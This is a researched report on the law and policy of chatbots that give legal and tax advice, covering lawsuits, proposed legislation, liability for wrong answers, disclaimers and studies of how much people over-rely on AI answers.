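The interference claim looks like the weakest of the three. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America itself says that Illinois law requires the defendant to have known about the contract and intentionally induced someone to break it. Automated monitoring doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had heard of the settlement. Stanford Law School is more optimistic about this claim and the abuse of process claim because it says they require only foreseeable harm, but that doesn't match the elements Nippon lists.

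The licensing claim has a better factual basis, since drafting pleadings clearly falls within the 1933 definition. Its difficulty is that Nippon sued under the Attorney Act, which Illinois wrote for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 law on corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending in October 2026, so no court has decided whether any of these claims can go ahead.

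### What the companies' own rules say

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America also relies on OpenAI's 29 October 2025 change to its usage policies. The new wording prohibits using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Nippon says the terms did not prohibit legal uses before then, and treats the delay as evidence of OpenAI's complicity. This overstates the change, because OpenAI's policies in 2023 already prohibited offering tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed it.

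The policy would cover a business that sold ChatGPT's answers to tenants, but its wording leaves unclear whether a tenant who asks about her own eviction is "providing" advice to anyone. Its scope also depends on local licensing law. Most legal advice in England does not require a licence, so the phrase "that requires a license" covers much less there. The policy is a rule for users, and ChatGPT kept answering legal questions after it took effect.

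Anthropic's 2025 policy addresses the same risk by setting conditions for businesses that use Claude to give legal guidance to consumers. They must have a qualified professional review the output and must disclose that they are using AI. This would protect the tenant better than a general warning, but the cost of human review offsets much of the savings from using a chatbot.

### New York's chatbot bill

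In April 2025, New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced Senate Bill S7263, which would set rules specifically for chatbots. She has pointed to documented cases of chatbots giving users false medical licence numbers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *New York's Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism* (2026).

The original bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), covered much more than fake licence numbers. It barred operators from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The bill applied to law and many other professions. Users could sue for their losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. An operator could not escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot.

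Unlike the New York bill, Texas law lets a software publisher stay within the licensing rules by adding a notice. In 1999 a federal judge decided that a program called *Quicken Family Lawyer* amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

Critics of S7263 had several good arguments. Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that the bill was supposedly about impersonation but would punish a chatbot that openly said it wasn't a lawyer. The bill did not define "substantive" or explain what it meant to "permit" a response, and it made no exception for tools that lawyers use and supervise. Roberts expected companies to disable useful features, which would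 mostly hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer.

A developer of Roxanne AI, a chatbot that gives tenants plain-language guidance, wrote in City Limits that the bill would make such tools illegal. The free-speech group FIRE argues that the US Constitution protects chatbot output because developers and users both express themselves through it.

Some of the criticism was overstated. The original bill banned "information" only where a human would break the law by giving it, and anyone may lawfully give general information about notice periods. Roberts also cited ChatGPT as a model whose developer would be exempt, but the exemption was for developers that license their technology to another operator, and OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself. Still, a company deciding whether to answer "Is that legal?" would have had to guess how a New York court would rule, and the safest response would often have been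 to refuse.

A committee of the New York State Bar Association also supported the bill, arguing in the *Memorandum in Support* (2026) that unregulated chatbots can mislead and harm people. But it had "significant concerns" about covering interior design and land surveying in the same bill as professions that affect people's health or constitutional rights. It wanted separate rules for each profession, starting with the most serious risks. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, suspected that the bill might do more to expand litigation than to reduce unlicensed practice.

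The New York State Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026 and met many of these objections. Under the new text, an operator must not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a human. The attorney general would enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and users would lose the right to sue under it. An operator would not be liable if a user had deliberately got around its safeguards. A notice that the chatbot is not human would still be no defence. This is more reasonable in a law about impersonation, since a small label should not excuse a chatbot that gives a false bar number.

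If this version became law, a chatbot that presented itself honestly as software could probably write the tenant's defence without violating it, although New York's existing licensing rules would still apply. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. Legislators adjourned that week, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* does not list it among the AI measures they passed. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) shows it still in committee in November. The two-year session ends with 2026, so supporters would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

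### False claims and free speech

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", without deciding whether its product practised law. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check the output's quality. In February 2025, the FTC finalised an order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

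This approach avoids the line between information and advice, because the FTC only had to compare the advertising with the evidence. But it leaves a large gap, since a company that makes modest claims can give terrible advice without violating an order like this one. According to Nippon, Dela Torre's trouble came from ChatGPT's answers about her lawyer and her case, which more careful advertising might not have changed.

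Licensing rules also restrict speech, which gives their opponents a constitutional argument. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt collection lawsuits. The volunteers would help people decide whether to respond and help them fill in the state's response form. This was clearly advice, and New York's licensing law prohibited it. Upsolve and a pastor in the Bronx sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James.

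A federal judge ruled for them in 2022. He decided that the law, as applied to the volunteers, restricted speech because of its content. The state therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the narrowest workable restriction, and he thought it would probably fail. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside his order. It agreed that the law restricted the volunteers' speech but held that the restriction did not depend on content. The state therefore has to meet only intermediate scrutiny, an easier standard that requires an important reason and a law that does not restrict much more speech than necessary. It sent the case back for the judge to apply that standard.

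*Upsolve v. James* is of limited help to chatbot companies. It treats individual legal advice as speech, but it also makes licensing rules easier to defend. Upsolve's programme was narrow, with trained volunteers, one kind of case and one form. A state has much more reason to worry about a chatbot that will draft any document for any user. The court was also considering human speakers, so FIRE's argument that software output deserves the same protection remains open.

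### Access, protection and the proposals in between

One argument for letting these tools give advice is that low-income people rarely get enough legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in its 2022 report *The Justice Gap* that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Without a chatbot, many of them would have to guess. A strict rule against advice would also withhold the most useful part of the answer. The tenant can find the five-day notice period on a website, but she needs to know that her landlord filed too early. Roxanne AI's developer compares the chatbot to a knowledgeable friend, the kind that people with money already have.

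The case for protection is that people who need legal help are often badly placed to judge it. They may not discover a mistake until they have missed a deadline or lost their home. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) describes licensing as a way to maintain standards and protect the public from abuse and fraud. Bad advice also costs other people money. Nippon says it spent about $300,000 responding to Dela Torre, and the court had to read the filings too. Two recent studies cited by Kalish flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves, so even a modest rate of hopeless motions could be expensive.

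Whether a chatbot's legal help is an improvement depends largely on what it replaces. If the tenant would otherwise have missed her hearing, an imperfect defence could be a big improvement. Dela Torre already had essentially correct advice from a lawyer, and according to Nippon, ChatGPT led her to reject that advice. JUSTICE's survey suggests that her case is unusual, since very few people relied on a chatbot alone, but it didn't cover cases where the chatbot and the lawyer disagreed.

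One proposal is a safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability if it met certain conditions. Stanford Law School suggests three: fixed refusals to give tailored legal conclusions, records that let someone audit an answer, and warnings about missing information, such as the jurisdiction or the stage of a case. An independent body would check the product before release. The records and warnings seem sensible. Fixed refusals are harder to defend, because they would block "Is that legal?" along with "Write my defence", and the tenant would lose a simple answer that could save her home. They would also depend on sorting questions correctly, which GOV.UK Chat's designers have found difficult.

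Licensed trials would produce better evidence. Utah's Supreme Court began one in 2020, allowing approved companies to offer legal services that its rules would otherwise prohibit if they report data on their services and complaints. A state could approve a tenant chatbot on the same terms, limit it to eviction cases and track how its users fare in court. However, people may never realise they received bad advice, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the advice was good unless someone also checks the answers.

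An AI service can also operate inside the existing system, as one does in England. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The client has to approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. The firm must also carry insurance, so its clients get most of the protections that Dela Torre gave up when she fired her lawyers. A contested eviction would be much harder to handle this way than small debt claims, which are repetitive and involve limited sums.

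Japan may go further and change the licensing rules themselves. According to *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (정, 2026), the government plans to revise them so that bans on unlicensed work do not hold back AI services in law and tax. Ministers and experts first met in October 2026 and aim to agree on the principles by the end of the year.

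## Who is responsible for a wrong answer, and whether a disclaimer protects them

Someone who relied on GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer about giving a house to a sister could owe tens of thousands of pounds in tax, based on the figures in LITRG's example. HMRC would normally collect the tax from the person who gave the house away, because a wrong answer does not change what they legally owe. LITRG reminds users that they are responsible for complying with the tax rules, and suggests taking screenshots of the chatbot's answers.

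The harm from the mistake depends on when the user asked. Someone who had already given the house away owed the tax anyway, and would only have known to set the money aside. Someone who was still deciding might have kept the house with a correct answer. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) makes the same distinction for American taxpayers, but adds that a surprise bill can also hurt people who asked afterwards, if they have made commitments they cannot easily undo.

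The user may want to recover the loss from the body that runs the chatbot, the company that built the model, or any accountant who passed the answer on.

### A company that runs a chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could get a reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

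Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

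Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The defendant made it negligently.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling them a service, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page did not help the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more trustworthy than another, or should have to check one against the other. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

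He awarded $650.88 in Canadian dollars, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes in his decision actually give a difference of $670.88, so Moffatt seems to have lost $20 to arithmetic.)

Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada ruling is not a court decision. The case was also fairly easy, because the chatbot had misstated the airline's own rule, which the airline could have checked. If a letting agency's chatbot misstated housing law, a court would have to decide how much law a careful letting agency should know. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave a copy to Rivers, who decided the case, so he did not have to decide whether a well-drafted term would have protected the airline. The decision mentions no warning on the chatbot itself.

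### The company that built the model

A warning did matter in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. The person suing was the subject of the false statement, not someone who had followed it.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to an analysis by the think tank AEI, ChatGPT warned him that it could not open his link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. After further attempts, it produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue and never published it.

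Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim. The warnings were central to her finding that the output was not defamatory, because a statement is defamatory only if a reader could take it as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general disclaimers and ChatGPT's specific messages about the link and the date, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. She held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it.

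Walters also failed to prove fault. He had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and Cason did not accept that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. OpenAI's warnings again helped it on fault, because they were part of its efforts to prevent harm. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the claim in Walters v OpenAI was too weak to reveal much about stronger ones, but points out that if ordinary disclaimers are enough, defamation suits over hallucinations will fail. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will always give disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. As a model gets more accurate, believing it becomes more reasonable,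 so a standard warning should protect the developer less when the model is wrong.

Most people with a legal question are also unlike Riehl. The person with the house would have seen a general warning that AI makes mistakes, but nothing to suggest that this answer was doubtful. If they sued in negligence, the court would ask whether they had reasonably relied on the answer, and Riehl's experience and quick discovery of the error would be irrelevant.

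Claimants can also challenge how a company designed its product. A California jury found Meta negligent on this basis in March 2026, and Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that Nippon Life will similarly argue that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse. A warning is a weaker defence to this kind of claim, because the claimant can reply that a safer design was available.

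The user would struggle to use the design argument against Anthropic over the wrong answer about the house. Anthropic supplied the model, but GDS chose the sources, the instructions and the final checks. The user would have to show that the model caused the error, and even LITRG could not tell which step had failed.

### A professional who passes the answer on

The client would be much better placed if an accountant had asked the chatbot and repeated the answer, because the accountant owes the client a duty of care, probably has insurance, and cannot escape liability by blaming the tool. The chatbot's warning may protect the tool's operator, but it leaves the accountant with the loss and a weaker defence, since a trained adviser who had read it had even less excuse for not checking the answer.

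Many professionals start from simplified official material. Cauble asked 143 American tax preparers what sources they would consult about a client's question, without first mentioning publications from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). About 59% named informal IRS guidance or the IRS website. Only 4% said they typically used IRS publications without looking elsewhere, so most would have some chance of catching an error. Judges tend to be unsympathetic to professionals who don't check their sources, such as lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings.

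### When the government gives the answer

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him he would lose the pension only if he went over the limit two years in a row, and gave him an official document with the same rule. But in 1982 Congress had cut the period to one year. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

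His case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Richmond relied on estoppel, a principle that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. The Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as a statute permits. Congress had not authorised a pension for someone with Richmond's earnings, and an official's mistake could not authorise one, because officials could then in practice change a statute by describing it wrongly.

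Richmond could not have used Moffatt's argument either, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes misrepresentation. The Court also feared that liability would lead agencies to restrict the free information they give the public. It left open whether estoppel could succeed against the government in another kind of case, but noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel it had reviewed.

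The document Richmond received was correct when the government wrote it in 1981, but it had since become outdated. A chatbot that retrieves an outdated page can repeat the same mistake to thousands of people.

In the UK, a person can sometimes hold a public body to what it has said under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, but the doctrine applies narrowly in tax. HMRC's *Incorrect Advice to Customers*, part of its staff manual, starts from the position that advice that is wrong in law does not bind HMRC. A court may intervene only in exceptional circumstances, where applying the strict law would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. Practical Law's *Taxation and protection for legitimate expectation* (2014) explains that taxpayers can ordinarily expect only that HMRC will tax them according to statute, so anyone who wants more has to justify it.

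Monckton's *The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases* (2018) sets out the main conditions. HMRC's statement must be clear, unambiguous and "devoid of any relevant qualification". A taxpayer who asks for a ruling must also put "all his cards face up on the table" by giving full details of the transaction.

Taxpayers may not be protected even when HMRC's own guidance is clearly wrong. HMRC's international manual wrongly stated that a certain relief was available, and HMRC then refused that relief to a company called Aozora. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in 2019, according to Macfarlanes' *Relying on HMRC’s guidance*. The magazine *Taxation* adds that Aozora had not specifically relied on the manual. It contrasts this with *Beardwood*, a 2018 case in which a tribunal held that a taxpayer who had checked HMRC's guidance about filing should have been able to rely on it.

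The person who gave away the house would have a difficult case. "No capital gains tax" is clear enough, but they had typed a short question into a system that asked for no further details, which falls far short of full disclosure. HMRC could also argue that the chatbot's standing warning was a relevant qualification, and that GDS, not HMRC, runs the chatbot. An appeals board made a similar point against Richmond, because the Navy had misinformed him but a different agency paid his pension.

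### Penalties and the tax authorities' own tools

A taxpayer who relied on a wrong answer is more likely to avoid a penalty than the tax itself. Penalties often depend on whether the taxpayer behaved reasonably, and waiving one does not give anyone a tax break that the legislature withheld. In the UK, someone who took reasonable care generally owes no penalty for an inaccurate return, so the screenshot LITRG suggests taking could be valuable.

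American law gives taxpayers a defence against penalties if they acted with reasonable cause and in good faith. Cauble explains that following informal IRS guidance does not automatically meet this test but can count in the taxpayer's favour. The IRS's manual also lets staff waive penalties when the IRS gave wrong advice orally. The taxpayer's own expertise matters too. In *Sadberry v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court refused to excuse an attorney who claimed to have relied on the instructions for a tax form.

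Taxpayers who blame private software have done badly in court. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) describes a company that told the Tax Court its software had malfunctioned. The court noted that the record did not show what had gone wrong or whether the company's own inputs might have caused it. A chatbot user who kept no copy of the conversation would have the same problem showing what went wrong.

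The IRS also has an automated tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks a series of fixed questions and then gives an answer. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied this and similar tools across the US government and interviewed the officials who run them. The officials were confident that the answers were correct because agency staff, including lawyers, had vetted them. They agreed that users could not legally rely on the answers, and some thought users did not rely on them in practice, since people still had to fill in a form afterwards. One of these officials admitted that no general disclaimer told users they could not legally rely on the answers. None of the tools gave the public an archive of old answers, so a user could struggle to prove later what the government had told them.

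Blank and Osofsky use the word "simplexity" for official explanations that make complicated law sound simple without changing it. Cauble discusses an example from their 2025 book, in which an employee asks the IRS tool whether the cost of an MBA is tax deductible. The tool's answer begins as though the cost is deductible, then adds that "employee educational expenses are no longer deductible". The employee might already have enrolled by the time they noticed that they could not claim the deduction. Like GOV.UK Chat's answer about the winter fuel payment, the IRS tool's answer put the decisive condition after the conclusion.

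Wrong answers can also cost people money by being too strict. In another of the book's examples, a student with a swimming scholarship reads in the tool's answer that she must pay tax on it. That answer may be wrong, and if she discovers the error too late to amend her return, she will not get more time because she relied on the tool.

Officials told Blank and Osofsky that their agency's tools worked well because the answers matched its other guidance. Cauble tested whether people draw the same conclusions from a tool as from written guidance. In her example, a man with breathing difficulties follows his doctor's advice to leave a city filled with wildfire smoke and wants to deduct the cost of the trip. Of 176 people who read the IRS publication, 77% concluded that he could not. Of 174 others who worked through the tool's questions, 53% reached that conclusion. The law on this point is uncertain,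 so neither group was clearly wrong. But an agency should not assume that a tool is safe because lawyers approved the text behind it.

Blank and Osofsky want agencies to let people rely on automated guidance as a defence against penalties. They would also bind the agency to fixed statements that are the same for everyone, but not to answers that depend on what the user enters. Cauble objects that the IRS tool offers a limited set of choices, so the agency can work out every possible answer in advance. Users also have more reason to rely on an answer that appears to fit their circumstances. Cauble still thinks it is probably untenable to let misled people pay less tax than they owe, but finds this conclusion unsatisfying for those who acted in good faith.

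The objection applies only partly to GOV.UK Chat. Its users have at least as much reason to think that an answer fits their circumstances, but the government cannot predict what a generative model will write. American agencies had avoided generative AI for legal guidance partly for this reason.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, drew on Blank and Osofsky's research. Its Recommendation 2022-3, ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), is more cautious than their proposals. It asks agencies to:

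- give users a dated and timed written record of the conversation
- consider whether good-faith reliance should protect users from penalties
- announce prominently, including in that record, if the agency believes it can depart from the tool's answers

ACUS did not recommend making any answer binding on an agency. Its proposals would still help, because a user who knew that the IRS was not bound by an answer would have a reason to check it before enrolling in an MBA program.

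### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using more than 2,000 city web pages. Reporters tested it in March 2024. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it told them that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also said landlords could discriminate against tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

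The chatbot's page already carried a note that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the report, the city labelled it a beta product and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. A city spokesperson told Quartz that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers. The city later improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and made visitors accept its limitations before using it. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup reports that by 4 February the city had taken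 it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended".

Before the errors became public, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had brought up the Air Canada case at a panel. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, meaning that a city could not risk losing the public's trust. His remark also describes the law fairly accurately, because New York courts are generally reluctant to hold public bodies to officials' mistakes. If a restaurant owner had followed the chatbot's answer and kept a share of the tips, the workers could still claim their money, because the city's mistake did not change their rights. The owner would then have to recover the loss from the city, despite its warnings and the courts' reluctance.

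### What a disclaimer can change

Two English cases show why the same warning might protect one provider but not another. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank about a client's finances, and the bank gave a favourable reply "without responsibility". When the client collapsed, the agency's claim against the bank failed because of that disclaimer. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor carelessly valued a modest house and tried to rely on a disclaimer when the buyer sued. The House of Lords held that this was unreasonable under a statute that limits such disclaimers. The buyer had paid for the valuation, the surveyor knew she would probably rely on it, and many buyers like her could not easily afford a second survey.

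A law firm that subscribes to a research product looks more like the advertising agency. It can check the sources, and ignoring a clear instruction to do so should count heavily against it. A tenant who pays for a legal chatbot because she cannot afford a solicitor looks more like the house buyer, and telling her to consult a solicitor may not be enough to protect the company. A company also weakens its disclaimer if its advertising or the chatbot encourages people to rely on the answers. Legislatures can settle the matter directly, as Texas did for legal software and New York's S7263 would do for chatbots that impersonate professionals.

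Governments depend much less on disclaimers, because the law often protects them without one. A warning on an official tool therefore serves mainly to inform people of a risk they already bear. People have good reason to expect the government to bear that risk, because it wrote the guidance, its name is on the tool, and the answer seems to respond to their own facts. A customer who relies on an airline's chatbot can at least hope for Moffatt's remedy, but a taxpayer who relies on a government tool may have no remedy, as happened to Richmond.

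*About GOV.UK Chat* warns users that AI can confidently give false information and tells them to double-check. It does not mention that HMRC may still charge the tax if they follow a wrong answer. It also advises users to clear old chats, which removes their access to the earlier answers. Anyone who does this without taking screenshots first loses their best evidence for getting a penalty waived.

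## How members of the public come to rely on wrong answers

A tool can make its users more accurate overall and still mislead them almost every time it makes a mistake. To measure over-reliance, researchers therefore separate what people do when the tool is right from what they do when it is wrong. Suppose the tool is right with probability $p$, and the user's accuracy is $a_R$ when the tool is right and $a_W$ when it is wrong. The joint accuracy of user and tool is then:

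$$A = p \times a_R + (1 - p) \times a_W$$

If the tool is right 90% of the time and the user's accuracies are 0.95 and 0.2, the joint accuracy is 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875. A user who would score 0.6 alone is much better off with the tool. Over 1,000 questions, the results look like this:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| User wrong | 45 | 80 | 125 |

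The user still gets 80% of the questions wrong when the tool does. For yes-or-no questions, this is also the over-reliance rate, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer must choose the right one. When there are more than two possible answers, a user can reject the tool's wrong answer and choose a different wrong answer, so researchers also record whether people agreed with the tool.

If the user would have answered 60 of those 100 questions correctly alone, the tool led to 40 fewer correct answers on those questions and 315 more on the rest. The tool helps on average, but a tenant whose eviction question is among the 40 gets a wrong answer when they would have been right without it.

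Over-reliance is hard to fix because the user would have scored slightly higher, 0.9, by always following the tool. Suppose a warning raises the user's accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 when the tool is wrong, but also makes them doubt good answers, lowering their accuracy from 0.95 to 0.9 when it is right. Joint accuracy drops to 0.86. The warning might still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does far more harm than ignoring a right one.

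### Advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a UK legal advice forum on Reddit. ChatGPT answered all of them, and three specialist lawyers each answered the questions in their own field.

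In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers. They rated how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 9 ("strongly agree"). In the first experiment, half the participants knew who had written each answer. The second repeated the test with the source hidden.

| Experiment | Participants | Source | Average for ChatGPT | Average for lawyers |
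|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Known | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People preferred ChatGPT's advice to lawyers' advice when they didn't know the source, and the second experiment confirmed this. The preference was modest, at half a point or less on a nine-point scale. When people knew the source, the difference was not statistically significant. More surprisingly, identifying advice as a lawyer's gave it no advantage.

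In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer or a model. They could tell the two apart only slightly better than by chance, scoring 0.59 on a measure where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. A score of 0.59 means that, for a random pair of answers, one from each source, there was a 59% chance that they rated the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer.

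Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether any of the advice was correct. If ChatGPT's answers were better, preferring them was good judgement, not over-reliance. Participants also did not have to act on the advice. Someone who rates an answer 7 out of 9 in a survey might still ring a housing charity before withholding rent. The format may also have favoured ChatGPT, since lawyers rarely advise in a single paragraph. Three lawyers are also too few to represent the profession.

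### When the AI is wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured over-reliance directly by controlling when the AI was wrong. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

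The first study had 359 participants. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

People with access to the AI consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

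The 79.8% figure overstates how much harm the AI did, because people working alone also got more than half the puzzles wrong, presumably often by choosing the same tempting answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, although the comparison includes people who never opened the chat and so understates the effect on those who did.

On these figures, even a bad tool can raise average accuracy. If the AI is right half the time, as it roughly was here, the formula gives a joint accuracy of about 51%, which is better than people achieved alone. An AI that was right only about 36% of the time would leave them as accurate as they were alone. This assumes that people would treat a worse tool the same way, which they might not do for long.

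Access to the AI also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, and it did not fall significantly as the AI gave more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call the whole pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The results fit that description, but some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

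Legal questions differ from these puzzles in ways that could increase or reduce over-reliance. Anyone can check the price of the ball with simple arithmetic, but a tenant can't work out a notice period by reasoning alone. A tenant also has much more to lose than a survey participant, and so may take more care.

### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Looking up a fact is closer to what people do with a legal question. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Each question came with a chatbot's answer already on the page, and each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a web search button or visit any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

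One question was about law: when did a country first recognise internet access as a basic human right? The correct answer, according to the researchers, was 2009, in France. The chatbot wrongly answered 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis without calling it a human right. Participants did worse on this question than on any other.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to visit other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

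Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate either. This may be partly because the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's mistake, so people who searched could easily find a page that repeated it. People who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher, but they had chosen to use those tools and may have differed from the others in other ways.

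Yazan and colleagues also tested the effect of the chatbot's tone. About half the participants got neutral answers, and the others got the same content with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" After adjustment for other factors, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people agree more often. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions participants got right.

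Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so the 199 who stayed may not be typical. If anything, people who know someone is recording their browsing might check more than usual.

### What makes a wrong answer persuasive

Fluent and confident wording is the most familiar explanation for over-reliance, but the evidence for it here is mostly indirect. ChatGPT's advice in the legal experiments was shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, compared with 170) but harder to read on a standard index. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, but have not yet tested this. Shaw and Nave's wrong answers all sounded confident, so they could not be compared with hesitant ones. The evidence that the conversational format matters is better. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderl and colleagues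 (2024), in which people found information more credible when it was presented as a conversation than as static text, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation.

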